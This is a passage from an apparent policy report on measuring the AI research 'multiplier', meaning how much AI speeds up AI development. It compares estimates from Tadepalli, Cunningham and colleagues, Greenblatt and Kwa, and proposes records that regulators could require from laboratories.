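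Each requirement has its own version of r, which must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, the share of tasks that AI can do, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is much closer to 1, at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli got that figure by comparing how fast AI was becoming more efficient, about 2.5-fold a year, with how fast laboratories were adding staff, about 2.4-fold a year.

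In simulations that drew every input at random from its plausible range, both requirements held 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of a runaway, because the ranges reflect how much published estimates disagree. Estimates of efficiency growth alone run from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a runaway occurs, more than learning everything else in the model. If a regulator could demand only one new number from laboratories, it should probably be their rate of efficiency growth.

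Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to establish whether the feedback is already strong enough today. The quantity they need is an elasticity, which measures how strongly one thing responds to another. In this case it is the percentage increase in research effort that a laboratory gets from a model one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They put the threshold at 0.15, or about 15% more effort per point, and the reasoning goes as follows:

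1. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled each year.
2. To keep up that pace without more people or chips, better AI would have to triple research effort every year by itself.
3. On past trends, a threefold improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about seven points.
4. Seven points must therefore triple research effort, which requires roughly 15% per point.

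Progress accelerates above the threshold because each year's improvements add more research effort than is needed to match that pace the next year. Below it, progress slows unless the laboratory keeps adding people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual return is about 9% per point. They start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, and when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold labour uplift from Claude in a survey. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase over the same 16 points.

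The true return was probably even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their uplift, and total research effort rises by less than labour uplift does.

The threshold itself is much less certain, and they call the whole calibration very rough. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, for which they list several estimates. The table shows how the threshold changes with that rate if their other assumptions stay the same.

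| What the estimate covers | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Threshold per index point | Would a 9% return exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training, at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 18% | No |
| Main training, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 3-fold | 15% | No |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 13% | No |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 7% | Yes |

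If the highest estimate is right, self-sustaining acceleration may already have begun. Faster growth in research effort, however, would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much more than threefold a year, in which case laboratories are getting less progress from each unit of effort than the calibration assumes.

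The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. Suppose labour went from no uplift to twofold over the first 12 of the 16 points, then to fourfold over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but the latest models would add 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published measurements that would show such a change.

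Even an acceleration that crosses the threshold can be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will improve some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to build a model. If AI cuts one process's use to a tenth, the total falls by 45%. The total can't fall by more than half unless AI also improves the other process. They point to a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on each run.

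### Why a regulator needs both the level and the growth

The multiplier's level determines how much time safeguards lose today, so it matters even if progress is bound to slow. Forethought expects full automation to give research a large initial boost, shortening the time in which software doubles in quality from about six months to perhaps one or two. If the first doubling took one month and r were only 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the one before. Software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Forethought thinks may be similar to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined. A regulator watching only for runaway progress would not flag this improvement, even though it would come when AI could already do all the research and would not need any new chips.

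How fast the multiplier grows determines how long a regulator has to act. Suppose the ceiling is 3. Laboratory C has had a multiplier of 2.5 for a year, while Laboratory D's has risen from 1 to 1.5 in the past six months. Laboratory C is doing more to shorten the time available for safeguards because its multiplier is higher. But if Laboratory D's multiplier keeps growing by half every six months, it will cross the ceiling in about ten months, and a regulator who reviews laboratories once a year could miss the crossing.

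The multiplier can rise while actual progress slows, so a rising multiplier is not proof that research has entered a runaway. Ideas would also get harder for people working without AI. In the growth equation, with staff numbers fixed, β therefore affects the rates with and without AI equally and cancels out of the multiplier. If β is 1 and the multiplier goes from 2 to 2.5 while software doubles in quality, the larger multiplier speeds progress up by a quarter but harder ideas halve it, leaving progress at about 63% of its earlier pace. With that β, the multiplier has to double each time software quality does to keep the pace steady.

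So a regulator has to compare growth in the multiplier with growth in software efficiency over the same period. It can also check the result against observed acceleration, after allowing for new chips and staff. Companies already have most of the figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

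The two quantities also suit different kinds of rule. Forethought proposes limiting the level by having companies commit not to exceed some multiple of the recent pace of software progress, such as five times, without specific precautions. Tadepalli suggests limiting the feedback itself, so that each doubling of research effort yields at most one doubling of efficiency. In Tadepalli's model this rules out a runaway however fast capability improves, and at the central estimate it would mean cutting the return on research effort by only about 6%. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so nobody could tell whether a laboratory had made a 6% cut. A limit on the level is easier to check, and if a regulator enforces it, a runaway can't go past the limit even when nobody knows λ or β.

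## Defining the multiplier exactly

To enforce a limit on the multiplier's level, a regulator needs a definition precise enough that two auditors who examine the same laboratory get the same number. The basic definition is a ratio:

multiplier = rate of AI progress now ÷ rate the same laboratory would have now without AI assistance

Both rates assume the same staff, computing power and state of knowledge. A company could still honestly report very different multipliers for the same month, because AI might make some tasks ten times faster, researchers four times as productive, and overall progress 1.8 times as fast.

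### From one task to a researcher's whole output

Speedups are easiest to see on single tasks. METR (2026) looked at work that seven of its technical staff did with a coding agent, and used a language model to estimate how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The agent appeared to make the work 1.5 to 13 times faster, but METR treated these figures as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff had become.

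One reason for caution is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in the 1960s to show how much a computer gains from speeding up part of a calculation. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then:

speedup of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 5 hours and everything else still takes 50. The project therefore takes 55 hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Making the coding 100 times faster would raise the speedup only to 1.98.

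Amdahl's law assumes that the project needs the same mix of work as before. But researchers can change the mix, for example by coding and testing five versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which is best. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives a formula for labour uplift that allows for this. For a tenfold speedup on half the work, the formula gives 1.8, the same as Amdahl's law, if extra code can't make up for other work at all. The uplift rises to the square root of ten, or about 3.2, under a standard assumption in economics that more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another.

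"Labour uplift" can itself mean several things. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI risk, distinguishes them by asking a different question for each.

| Kind of uplift | Question |
|---|---|
| Serial | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to get as much done as it does now? |
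| Parallel | How many times more staff would the company need, without AI, to get as much done as it does now? |
| Current work | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |

Making a team work four times faster (a fourfold serial uplift) speeds up research much more than making it four times larger (a fourfold parallel uplift), because people in the larger team duplicate some of each other's work and spend more time coordinating.

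Answers to the question about current work are usually too high, because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them quick. Suppose an engineer has an AI build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken 16 hours by hand. That counts as a 16-fold speedup, but without AI the engineer would probably not have built the dashboard, and the company would have lost little. METR (2026) tried to address this in a survey of AI users by asking about "value" uplift separately from "speed" uplift. It defined value as whatever the respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable.

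The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. When AI writes 90% of the code at a company, the company's researchers are not necessarily ten times as productive, because they still have to decide what to build, explain it to the AI and check the results. A regulator who asks for labour uplift should therefore ask for the serial kind, which is also the kind Greenblatt converts into progress.

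### The baseline

The denominator of the ratio is a rate that nobody observes, so the regulator has to specify which AI tools the hypothetical laboratory lacks. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it asked them to compare their productivity with having no AI assistance. Greenblatt would accept either no AI or only the AI of 2020, and the choice between them makes little practical difference. The AI Futures Project has used a baseline with no AI later than 2022. People may find it easier to remember working with the tools of 2022 than with none, but this baseline gives a slightly lower multiplier because it excludes whatever those tools contributed.

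A third possible baseline is the laboratory's actual rate in an earlier year, which gives an observed acceleration instead of the multiplier. Suppose Laboratory E now gains 24 index points a year, and auditors estimate that it would gain 15 without AI and 16 with only the AI of 2022. In 2022, with fewer chips and a smaller staff, it gained 12.

| Baseline | Rate under the baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
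| No AI assistance | 15 points a year | Multiplier of 1.6 |
| No AI later than 2022 | 16 points a year | Multiplier of 1.5 |
| The laboratory's actual rate in 2022 | 12 points a year | Observed acceleration of 2 |

Laboratory E would comply with a ceiling of 1.8 under the first two baselines but exceed it under the third, although nothing about the laboratory has changed.

Some definitions mix the two approaches. SiliconANGLE reported that in its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic looks for a doubling of progress beyond a historical baseline, "pre-AI-acceleration rates". But Anthropic also wants to count only the part of the acceleration that AI causes. At Laboratory E, AI adds 9 points a year, which is 60% of what the laboratory would gain today without AI but 75% of what it gained in 2022. The mixed definition therefore gives a multiplier of 1.75 instead of 1.6.

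Observed acceleration can exceed the multiplier even when AI contributes almost nothing. Before releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that its models' scores on its own capability index were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the two periods. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI of the time. The company couldn't publish the details, so outsiders can't verify most of this.

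Progress can also stay steady while AI speeds up research, because new ideas get harder to find. Suppose this difficulty would have cut progress from 12 points a year to 8, but AI kept it at 12. The multiplier is then 1.5, even though a chart of the laboratory's progress shows no acceleration. Something like this may already have happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes internal use of recent models as a "key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", and finds no clear signs of a dramatic acceleration beyond that rate.

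That finding undermines an argument in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview. In April, the company argued that if it saw no overall acceleration, it could be reasonably sure that AI was not accelerating progress. This is true only if progress would have held steady without AI. A regulator who relied on the argument could miss a multiplier of 1.5 or more.

The multiplier also needs a date, because the AI that helped to build a model is older than the model. Anthropic reasoned that even if AI had caused the jump to Mythos Preview, that AI would have been earlier models, so the jump would reveal little about what Mythos Preview could do for research. Greenblatt thinks this is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger model should speed it up even more. To apply a ceiling today, an auditor needs the multiplier for the AI that researchers are using today,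 including unreleased models.

### One company or the whole field

A multiplier for one company can differ from the multiplier for the field, partly because companies learn from each other. Suppose half of a company's improvements come from its own research and half from copying competitors, and AI doubles the speed of research everywhere. If this company alone lost its AI, its own research would go half as fast, but it could still copy as much as before. Its progress would fall to 75% of the present rate, so the company's multiplier is 1.33. If every company lost its AI, progress would fall by half, so the field's multiplier is 2.

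The higher figure is the better guide to how much time AI is taking away from safety research and lawmaking, because society has to keep up with the field. But a regulator can only hold a company responsible for its own research. The simplest solution is to measure the speed of each company's own work and leave out what it copies. A regulator may also want a separate figure for the field, since ten companies that each stay just under the ceiling could still together move the field very quickly.

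The definition also has to specify which kinds of progress count. AI assistance can speed up the search for better algorithms without making a company's next training run larger. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress and training runs keep growing as before, overall progress is only 1.67 times as fast (2/3 × 2 + 1/3). Davidson's 2023 estimate attributed about half of progress to software, which would make the figure 1.5.

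AI also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, which allow larger training runs. Observed acceleration includes this effect, but the multiplier does not.

A regulator who wants one number for each company could define the multiplier as "the company's present rate of overall AI progress from its own research and training, divided by the rate it would have today with the same staff, chips and knowledge but no AI assistance." Anyone who reports a multiplier for algorithmic progress alone should say so, because it will be higher than the overall multiplier for the same company.

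### Converting labour uplift into progress

One way to estimate the multiplier is to start from labour uplift and ask how much faster the research goes as a result. Greenblatt begins with a simple case: if everyone at a company worked four times as fast and the company also had four times as much experiment compute, its research would go four times as fast. The question is how much of that speedup remains when only the labour increases. Greenblatt's answer is a formula in which the two inputs share the credit:

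speedup of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here "labour" is the serial uplift, and "compute" is how many times more experiment compute the company has than in the baseline. The exponents add to 1, so multiplying both inputs by four multiplies progress by four. If experiment compute stays fixed, the compute term is 1. A labour uplift of 4 then makes algorithmic progress about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), and an uplift of 40 makes it about 7.6 times as fast.

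The formula describes the speed of research at one moment and does not account for ideas getting harder to find later. It therefore fits the definition of the multiplier, which compares two laboratories that start from the same knowledge. The exponents are educated guesses. Greenblatt also considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute.

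The formula also helps separate the multiplier from observed acceleration. Kwa considers a company whose labour uplift from AI reaches 3.52 over two years while its compute grows eightfold. The labour uplift doubles the speed of research, and the extra compute multiplies it by another 2.5, so research goes 5.1 times as fast. Kwa finds this alarming, because a company that tracks only AI's contribution would reach a limit of 2 when its research was already five times as fast.

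A regulator also has to decide how to count the chips that run AI agents, because a laboratory without AI could use those chips for experiments. Suppose agents take up a quarter of a company's research chips. The company then has three-quarters as much experiment compute as the AI-free laboratory, which multiplies its speed by 0.75^0.45, or 0.88. A labour uplift of 4 therefore speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.1. If the rule requires computing power to be equal, the lower figure is correct. The difference will grow as companies give more of their chips to agents.

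Greenblatt converts algorithmic progress into overall progress using the split between algorithms and training runs. A labour uplift of 4 makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling overall progress requires a labour uplift of about 5.3, because algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast to make up for training runs that grow no faster. Kwa's figure of 3.52 is the uplift that doubles algorithmic progress alone, so it is too low for a ceiling on overall progress.

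### Why Anthropic expects much less progress from the same uplift

The Mythos Preview card gives a much lower estimate of how far productivity uplift speeds up overall progress. Staff surveyed reported an average uplift of about fourfold, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40-fold. If a single exponent x links labour to overall progress, then 40^x = 2 and x is about 0.19. Doubling everyone's productivity would then speed up progress by 14%, compared with 31% on Greenblatt's figures.

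Greenblatt is very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate and thinks a true uplift of 40 would much more than double progress. Greenblatt says the AI Futures Project's model would require an uplift of only around 8 to double progress.

Anthropic's 0.19 is for overall progress and Greenblatt's 0.55 is for algorithms, so comparing them directly would be misleading. If a third of progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt believes, Anthropic's statement implies an exponent of about 0.25 for algorithms. The table shows overall progress under that exponent and under the three that Greenblatt mentions, with experiment compute fixed.

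| Exponent on labour | Overall progress at an uplift of 4 | Overall progress at an uplift of 40 | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.1 times as fast | 9.2 times as fast | 3.7 |
| 0.55, Greenblatt's main estimate | 1.8 times as fast | 5.4 times as fast | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast | 21 |
| 0.25, implied by Anthropic | 1.3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 40 |

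Anthropic's position is only a little below the range that Greenblatt finds plausible. That range is too wide to be much use to a regulator. If the uplift is 4, overall progress may have sped up by a third or already doubled.

As Kwa points out, Anthropic has not published its method, so the reasons for the gap are partly guesswork. The most likely one is that Anthropic considers experiment compute a tighter bottleneck than Greenblatt does. The card stresses that researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, whereas Greenblatt's formula lets extra labour keep making up for scarce compute, with no upper limit. At the opposite extreme, Amdahl's law sets a firm limit. If experiments take up 55% of research time and AI can't shorten them, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, an uplift of 40 raises that only to 1.8, and no amount of labour could double progress.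 An assumption between these two extremes would produce Anthropic's figure. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, so its result for an uplift of 40 is outside that range.

Anthropic may also be estimating something slightly different. The card mentions that returns to research effort diminish over time, which Greenblatt sets aside. Keeping progress at double speed for a year takes more labour than reaching double speed today. If Anthropic's estimate accounts for this, its conversion will understate the multiplier as defined here.

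Alternatively, the fourfold figure may not measure serial uplift. Anthropic warns that productivity "on individual tasks" does not carry over fully into research progress. Greenblatt concedes that the company's claim could be fair if the survey mostly captured people's impressions and had no clear connection to any particular kind of uplift. In that case, 40 would mean something only on the survey's own scale, and nobody could use it in a formula.

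Kwa thinks Anthropic's estimates look low mainly because the company is measuring overall progress while others measure researchers' productivity. That difference explains how labour uplift can be well above 2 while the multiplier is below 2. But it does not settle the disagreement over how to convert one into the other, because Greenblatt and Anthropic both start with labour uplift and use it to estimate overall progress.

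Even so, the two sides give similar estimates of the multiplier in April. Anthropic's fourfold uplift and weak conversion imply a multiplier of about 1.3. Greenblatt doubted the fourfold figure and guessed, with low confidence, that the true serial uplift was about 1.55, which the formula converts into a multiplier of about 1.2. The difference between their conversions becomes important as AI improves. If labour uplift grew tenfold from each starting point, Anthropic's multiplier would reach 2 and Greenblatt's would reach 3.3. With a ceiling of 3, the same company could be well within the limit or already over it, depending on whose conversion the regulator used.

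Greenblatt wants Anthropic either to publish the model behind its conversion or to let outsiders review it privately. A regulator could require the same of every company. It could also fix the conversion in advance, so that no company can switch to a more convenient one after its labour uplift has risen.

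## Estimating the multiplier from researchers' time and code

Whichever conversion a regulator chooses, it first needs a reliable figure for labour uplift. The most direct way to get one is a randomised trial, in which people do randomly chosen tasks with AI and the rest without it. Such trials are getting harder to run. When METR (2026) surveyed the developers in one of its trials, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

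Companies also record how much code their staff produce. Growth in that code narrows down what the labour uplift could be, though the two are not the same. In July 2026 Kwa used Anthropic's published figures this way to estimate a labour uplift of about 2.5.

### What Anthropic has published

Engineers "merge" code when they add finished work to their company's shared codebase. At Anthropic, the number of lines merged per engineer per day stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By the second quarter, the number of lines merged per engineer per day was eight times the old level.

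Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. Kwa uses 2021–2024. If the baseline includes 2025, when output was already rising, output has grown more than eightfold since 2021–2024.

Claude's reported share of merged code rose from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Its true share is probably higher, because one of Anthropic's footnotes says that its system for attributing code has gaps and that the remainder includes files other software generated automatically. If people had written the remaining 20% by hand, the eightfold growth in code would mean that each of them wrote up to 1.6 times as much by hand as before AI (20% of 8), which would be odd. Kwa's method uses only the eightfold growth, so it doesn't need Claude's share.

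The method requires an estimate of how much of their time researchers spent coding before AI, and the data on this are poor. Kwa assumes half, roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how they divided their time but did not have the capacity to analyse the answers.

A few other sources describe how working time has changed. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes staff turning to "meta-work", or monitoring AI agents and building tools to keep track of them. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that the share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Neither figure gives the share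 of time researchers spend on code.

### From code growth to labour uplift

Kwa's model divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. It assumes that AI speeds up only the coding. The model has five quantities:

- M is how many times more code each person produces, which is 8.
- g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding.
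- U is the labour uplift, of the serial kind.
- s is the share of time that went to coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be 0.5.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well code can take the place of other work.

More exactly, if the time needed to write a given amount of code falls by 1% relative to other work, researchers who divide their time well will raise their ratio of code to other work by σ%. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra code alone is useless. At σ = 1, researchers spend the same share of their time on coding however fast it becomes. As coding gets faster, they move time into it if σ is above 1 and out of it if σ is below 1.

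Anthropic has published M but not g, so Kwa works backwards from code growth to uplift:

1. In a standard economic model, the uplift is U = [s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1)).
2. Raising both sides to the power σ − 1 gives U^(σ−1) = s × g^(σ−1) + (1 − s). The first term on the right belongs to coding and the second to everything else.
3. Researchers who divide their time to get the most done give coding a share equal to its part of that total, which is s × g^(σ−1) ÷ U^(σ−1).
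4. Coding's share used to be s, so the time spent on it has changed by a factor of g^(σ−1) ÷ U^(σ−1).
5. Code growth is the speedup per hour multiplied by the change in hours. Therefore M = g × g^(σ−1) ÷ U^(σ−1), or M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1).

If σ is 2 and s is one half, the formula in step 1 becomes U = (g + 1) ÷ 2, and the one in step 5 becomes 8 = g² ÷ U. Combining them gives g² = 4g + 4, so g is 4.83 and U is 2.91. In a 40-hour week, the researcher used to spend 20 hours coding and now spends about 33. At 4.83 times the old speed, those 33 hours produce as much code as 160 hours did before, which is eight times the original 20.

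The formula in step 1 divides by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 the uplift approaches M^s, which here is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The table compares three values of σ for the same 40-hour week.

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Hours spent coding | Hours spent on other work | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 7 | 33 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33 | 7 | 2.91 |

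The working weeks are very different, but the uplift hardly changes, because a higher σ has two opposite effects. If σ is higher, part of the extra code came from more time spent coding, so AI must have sped up each hour by less. But the extra code is also worth more, because it can replace more of the other work. Near σ = 1, the two effects cancel when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8. At M = 8, raising σ by 1 raises the uplift by only about 2%.

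Code growth is also evidence against the lowest values of σ. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let researchers do twice as much of the other work, so they would need only twice as much code. At σ = 0.3, an eightfold increase in code would require AI to make coding about 114 times faster while researchers spent just 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa finds this implausible and treats 0.5 as the lowest reasonable value.

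A regulator should not count on the coincidence lasting, because Kwa's eightfold figure is an average for the quarter, and a simple extrapolation puts code output above ten times the old level by the end of June. The next table applies the same formulas to other amounts of code growth, with s still at one half.

| Code growth (M) | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
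| 4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 9.0 |

With 32 times as much code, the uplift could be anywhere from 3.6 to 9. The method would become much less precise as AI contributed more, unless somebody had measured σ by then.

### What could make the estimate wrong

Even at M = 8, other assumptions affect the uplift far more than σ does. The table shows the uplift as those assumptions vary, with σ = 1 for the balance between code and other work.

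| Assumption | Labour uplift |
|---|---|
| Coding took half of researchers' time before AI, and all code is alike | 2.8 |
| Coding took only 30% of their time | 1.9 |
| Coding took 70% of their time | 4.3 |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Only 2.5 times as much useful code, once padding and low-value work are removed | 1.6 |
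| Reviewing AI's code takes up a fifth of the time for other work | 2.5 |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times faster | 3.2 |

The share of time spent coding has the largest effect, and Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary it. A range of 30% to 70% is not extreme, since some researchers mostly build infrastructure and others mostly decide which experiments to run.

Kwa does vary the kind of code. AI probably speeds up writing a throwaway script more than writing the code for an expensive training run, where a mistake can waste weeks of computing. Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If each kind took half of researchers' coding time before AI, eight times as much code overall implies that low-stakes coding became 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster. Much of the new code is then low-stakes, and the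 uplift is about 2.5.

AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI as when they were not. The table's figure of 1.83 is the middle of this wide range, which comes from older models. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about a twofold increase at Anthropic, because AI already wrote most of the company's code when output was 2.5 times the old level. The later rise to 8 times must have come mostly from something else.

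Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI has three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to reproduce each merged batch of changes in the codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, without AI. On a small but growing fraction of working days, a contributor produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. Padded code should affect this measure less than it affects a line count, but the three models could share a bias.

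Neither measure shows whether anyone needed the code. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but without AI Anthropic would probably have left the errors alone, so it did not gain four years of research.

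Kwa argues that even marginal code must be worth something, because people chose to spend time on it instead of core work. At METR, most people get less than a 25-fold speedup on such tasks. If they choose well, marginal code that would have taken an hour to write without AI is at least 4% as valuable as an hour of hand-written core code.

That argument, like the whole derivation, assumes that people spend their time where it does the most for research. They may not, because coding with agents can be enjoyable and produces something to show at the end of the day. The model uses the hours people spend on code to estimate its value. If researchers spend an extra ten hours a week on code that nobody needs, M and the estimated uplift both rise, even though research has lost those ten hours.

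Counting merged lines also misses problems that appear later. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good. The Korean summary reports that engineers were no more likely to delete or undo code written by agents than code written by people. This is some evidence of good quality, although code can also survive because nobody has looked at it closely. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Reading all this output would leave researchers less time for other work, but mistakes in unread output may surface only months later.

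The average could also mislead. Anthropic divides the total by everyone who has contributed code in the past 12 months, so if salespeople start submitting small changes, output per person falls even though no researcher has slowed down. Merged code also includes work on products. If AI mainly helps staff build those, the figure will overstate how much research has sped up.

Most of these corrections lower the estimate, but one raises it, because AI surely helps with some work besides coding. Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 a reasonable central figure. Nate Rush, a colleague, agrees that 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be nearly worthless, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. The table's figure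 of 1.6 comes from this suggestion.

By Greenblatt's conversion, an uplift of 2.5 makes algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress speeds up less, to about 1.4 times as fast, because training runs grow no faster than before. Anthropic's conversion gives about 1.2 for overall progress. If Kwa is right, Anthropic is below a ceiling of 2, but not far below if the ceiling counts only algorithmic progress. Code records also can't show that the company is safely below a ceiling of 1.3.

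### Records that would narrow the range

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how that automation affects progress and oversight. Five of them would help estimate the multiplier.

| Record | What it would add to a count of code | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | The present share of coding, and hours spent directing and reviewing AI | The share before AI, and thinking done away from a screen |
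| Defects in AI's work | Whether the code works, and how much people checked it | Whether the code was worth writing |
| Number of researchers, by team and seniority | Whose output belongs in the average | Why the number changed |
| How research computing power is divided | How much of it runs AI agents | How useful the agents' work is |
| Capital share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to computing | Whether AI is the reason |

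The record of researchers' time would help most. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for writing code, designing experiments, prompting AI and reviewing its output. The company would report the average and median share of time for each. This would largely solve the problem of σ. If code output reached 16 times the old level, the three uplifts in the earlier table would correspond to researchers spending about 10%, 50% and 90% of their time coding, so even a rough record could distinguish them.

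Tracking researchers' time from now on won't show what share of it went to coding before AI, which is the share that affects the estimate most. Old calendars might help. Researchers could also measure the coding speedup g directly, because the original share equals g times the present share, divided by M. For example, if coding is ten times faster, now takes 40% of researchers' time, and code has grown eightfold, then coding used to take 50%.

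METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how one might measure g. Participants spent eight hours trying to make a model-training script run faster, each using one of two Claude models that METR assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could inflate the result by taking on easier work. But the pilot compared two AI models, and measuring g requires a comparison with no AI. It would also require many tasks, since a single one can't represent a researcher's coding.

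To track defects, Chan and colleagues want companies to examine random samples of code, data analyses and logs of training runs. For each sample, the company would record what kind of human review it had, how serious any defects were and when somebody found them. A long delay before discovery would suggest that the company had saved time on review by putting off work until later. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of keeping this record as low to moderate, partly because people and AI often write different parts of the same work.

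None of the five records would show how much of the code is padding. A company could find out fairly cheaply by having a model delete every line the program does not need from samples of code written before and after the company adopted AI, then comparing what is left.

The capital share, which is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing, is the easiest measure to collect because accountants already have both numbers. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on research staff and other research costs, so its capital share is 75%. A year later it spends $8.5 billion and $1.5 billion, and the share is 85%. AI agents may have taken over work from people, or the company may have paid for a larger training run. Records of how the company divides its computing power would show which of these explains the increase.

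Companies would collect nearly all of this data themselves, and they might understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations gather some of it with a standard method, and that governments set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive figures, including how companies divide their computing power. Confidentiality will probably be necessary. When METR examined research speed inside Anthropic this autumn, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

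The spending and computing records will also matter more as people do less of the work. The *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* summary reports that by August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 hours in the research organisation. Kwa's method treats a researcher's time as the scarce resource and estimates how much more each hour achieves. Once agents run whole projects that nobody directs, code per researcher will be a poor measure of the speed of research, and a regulator will need to know what the agents' computing power produces.

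## Estimating the multiplier from experiments and computing power

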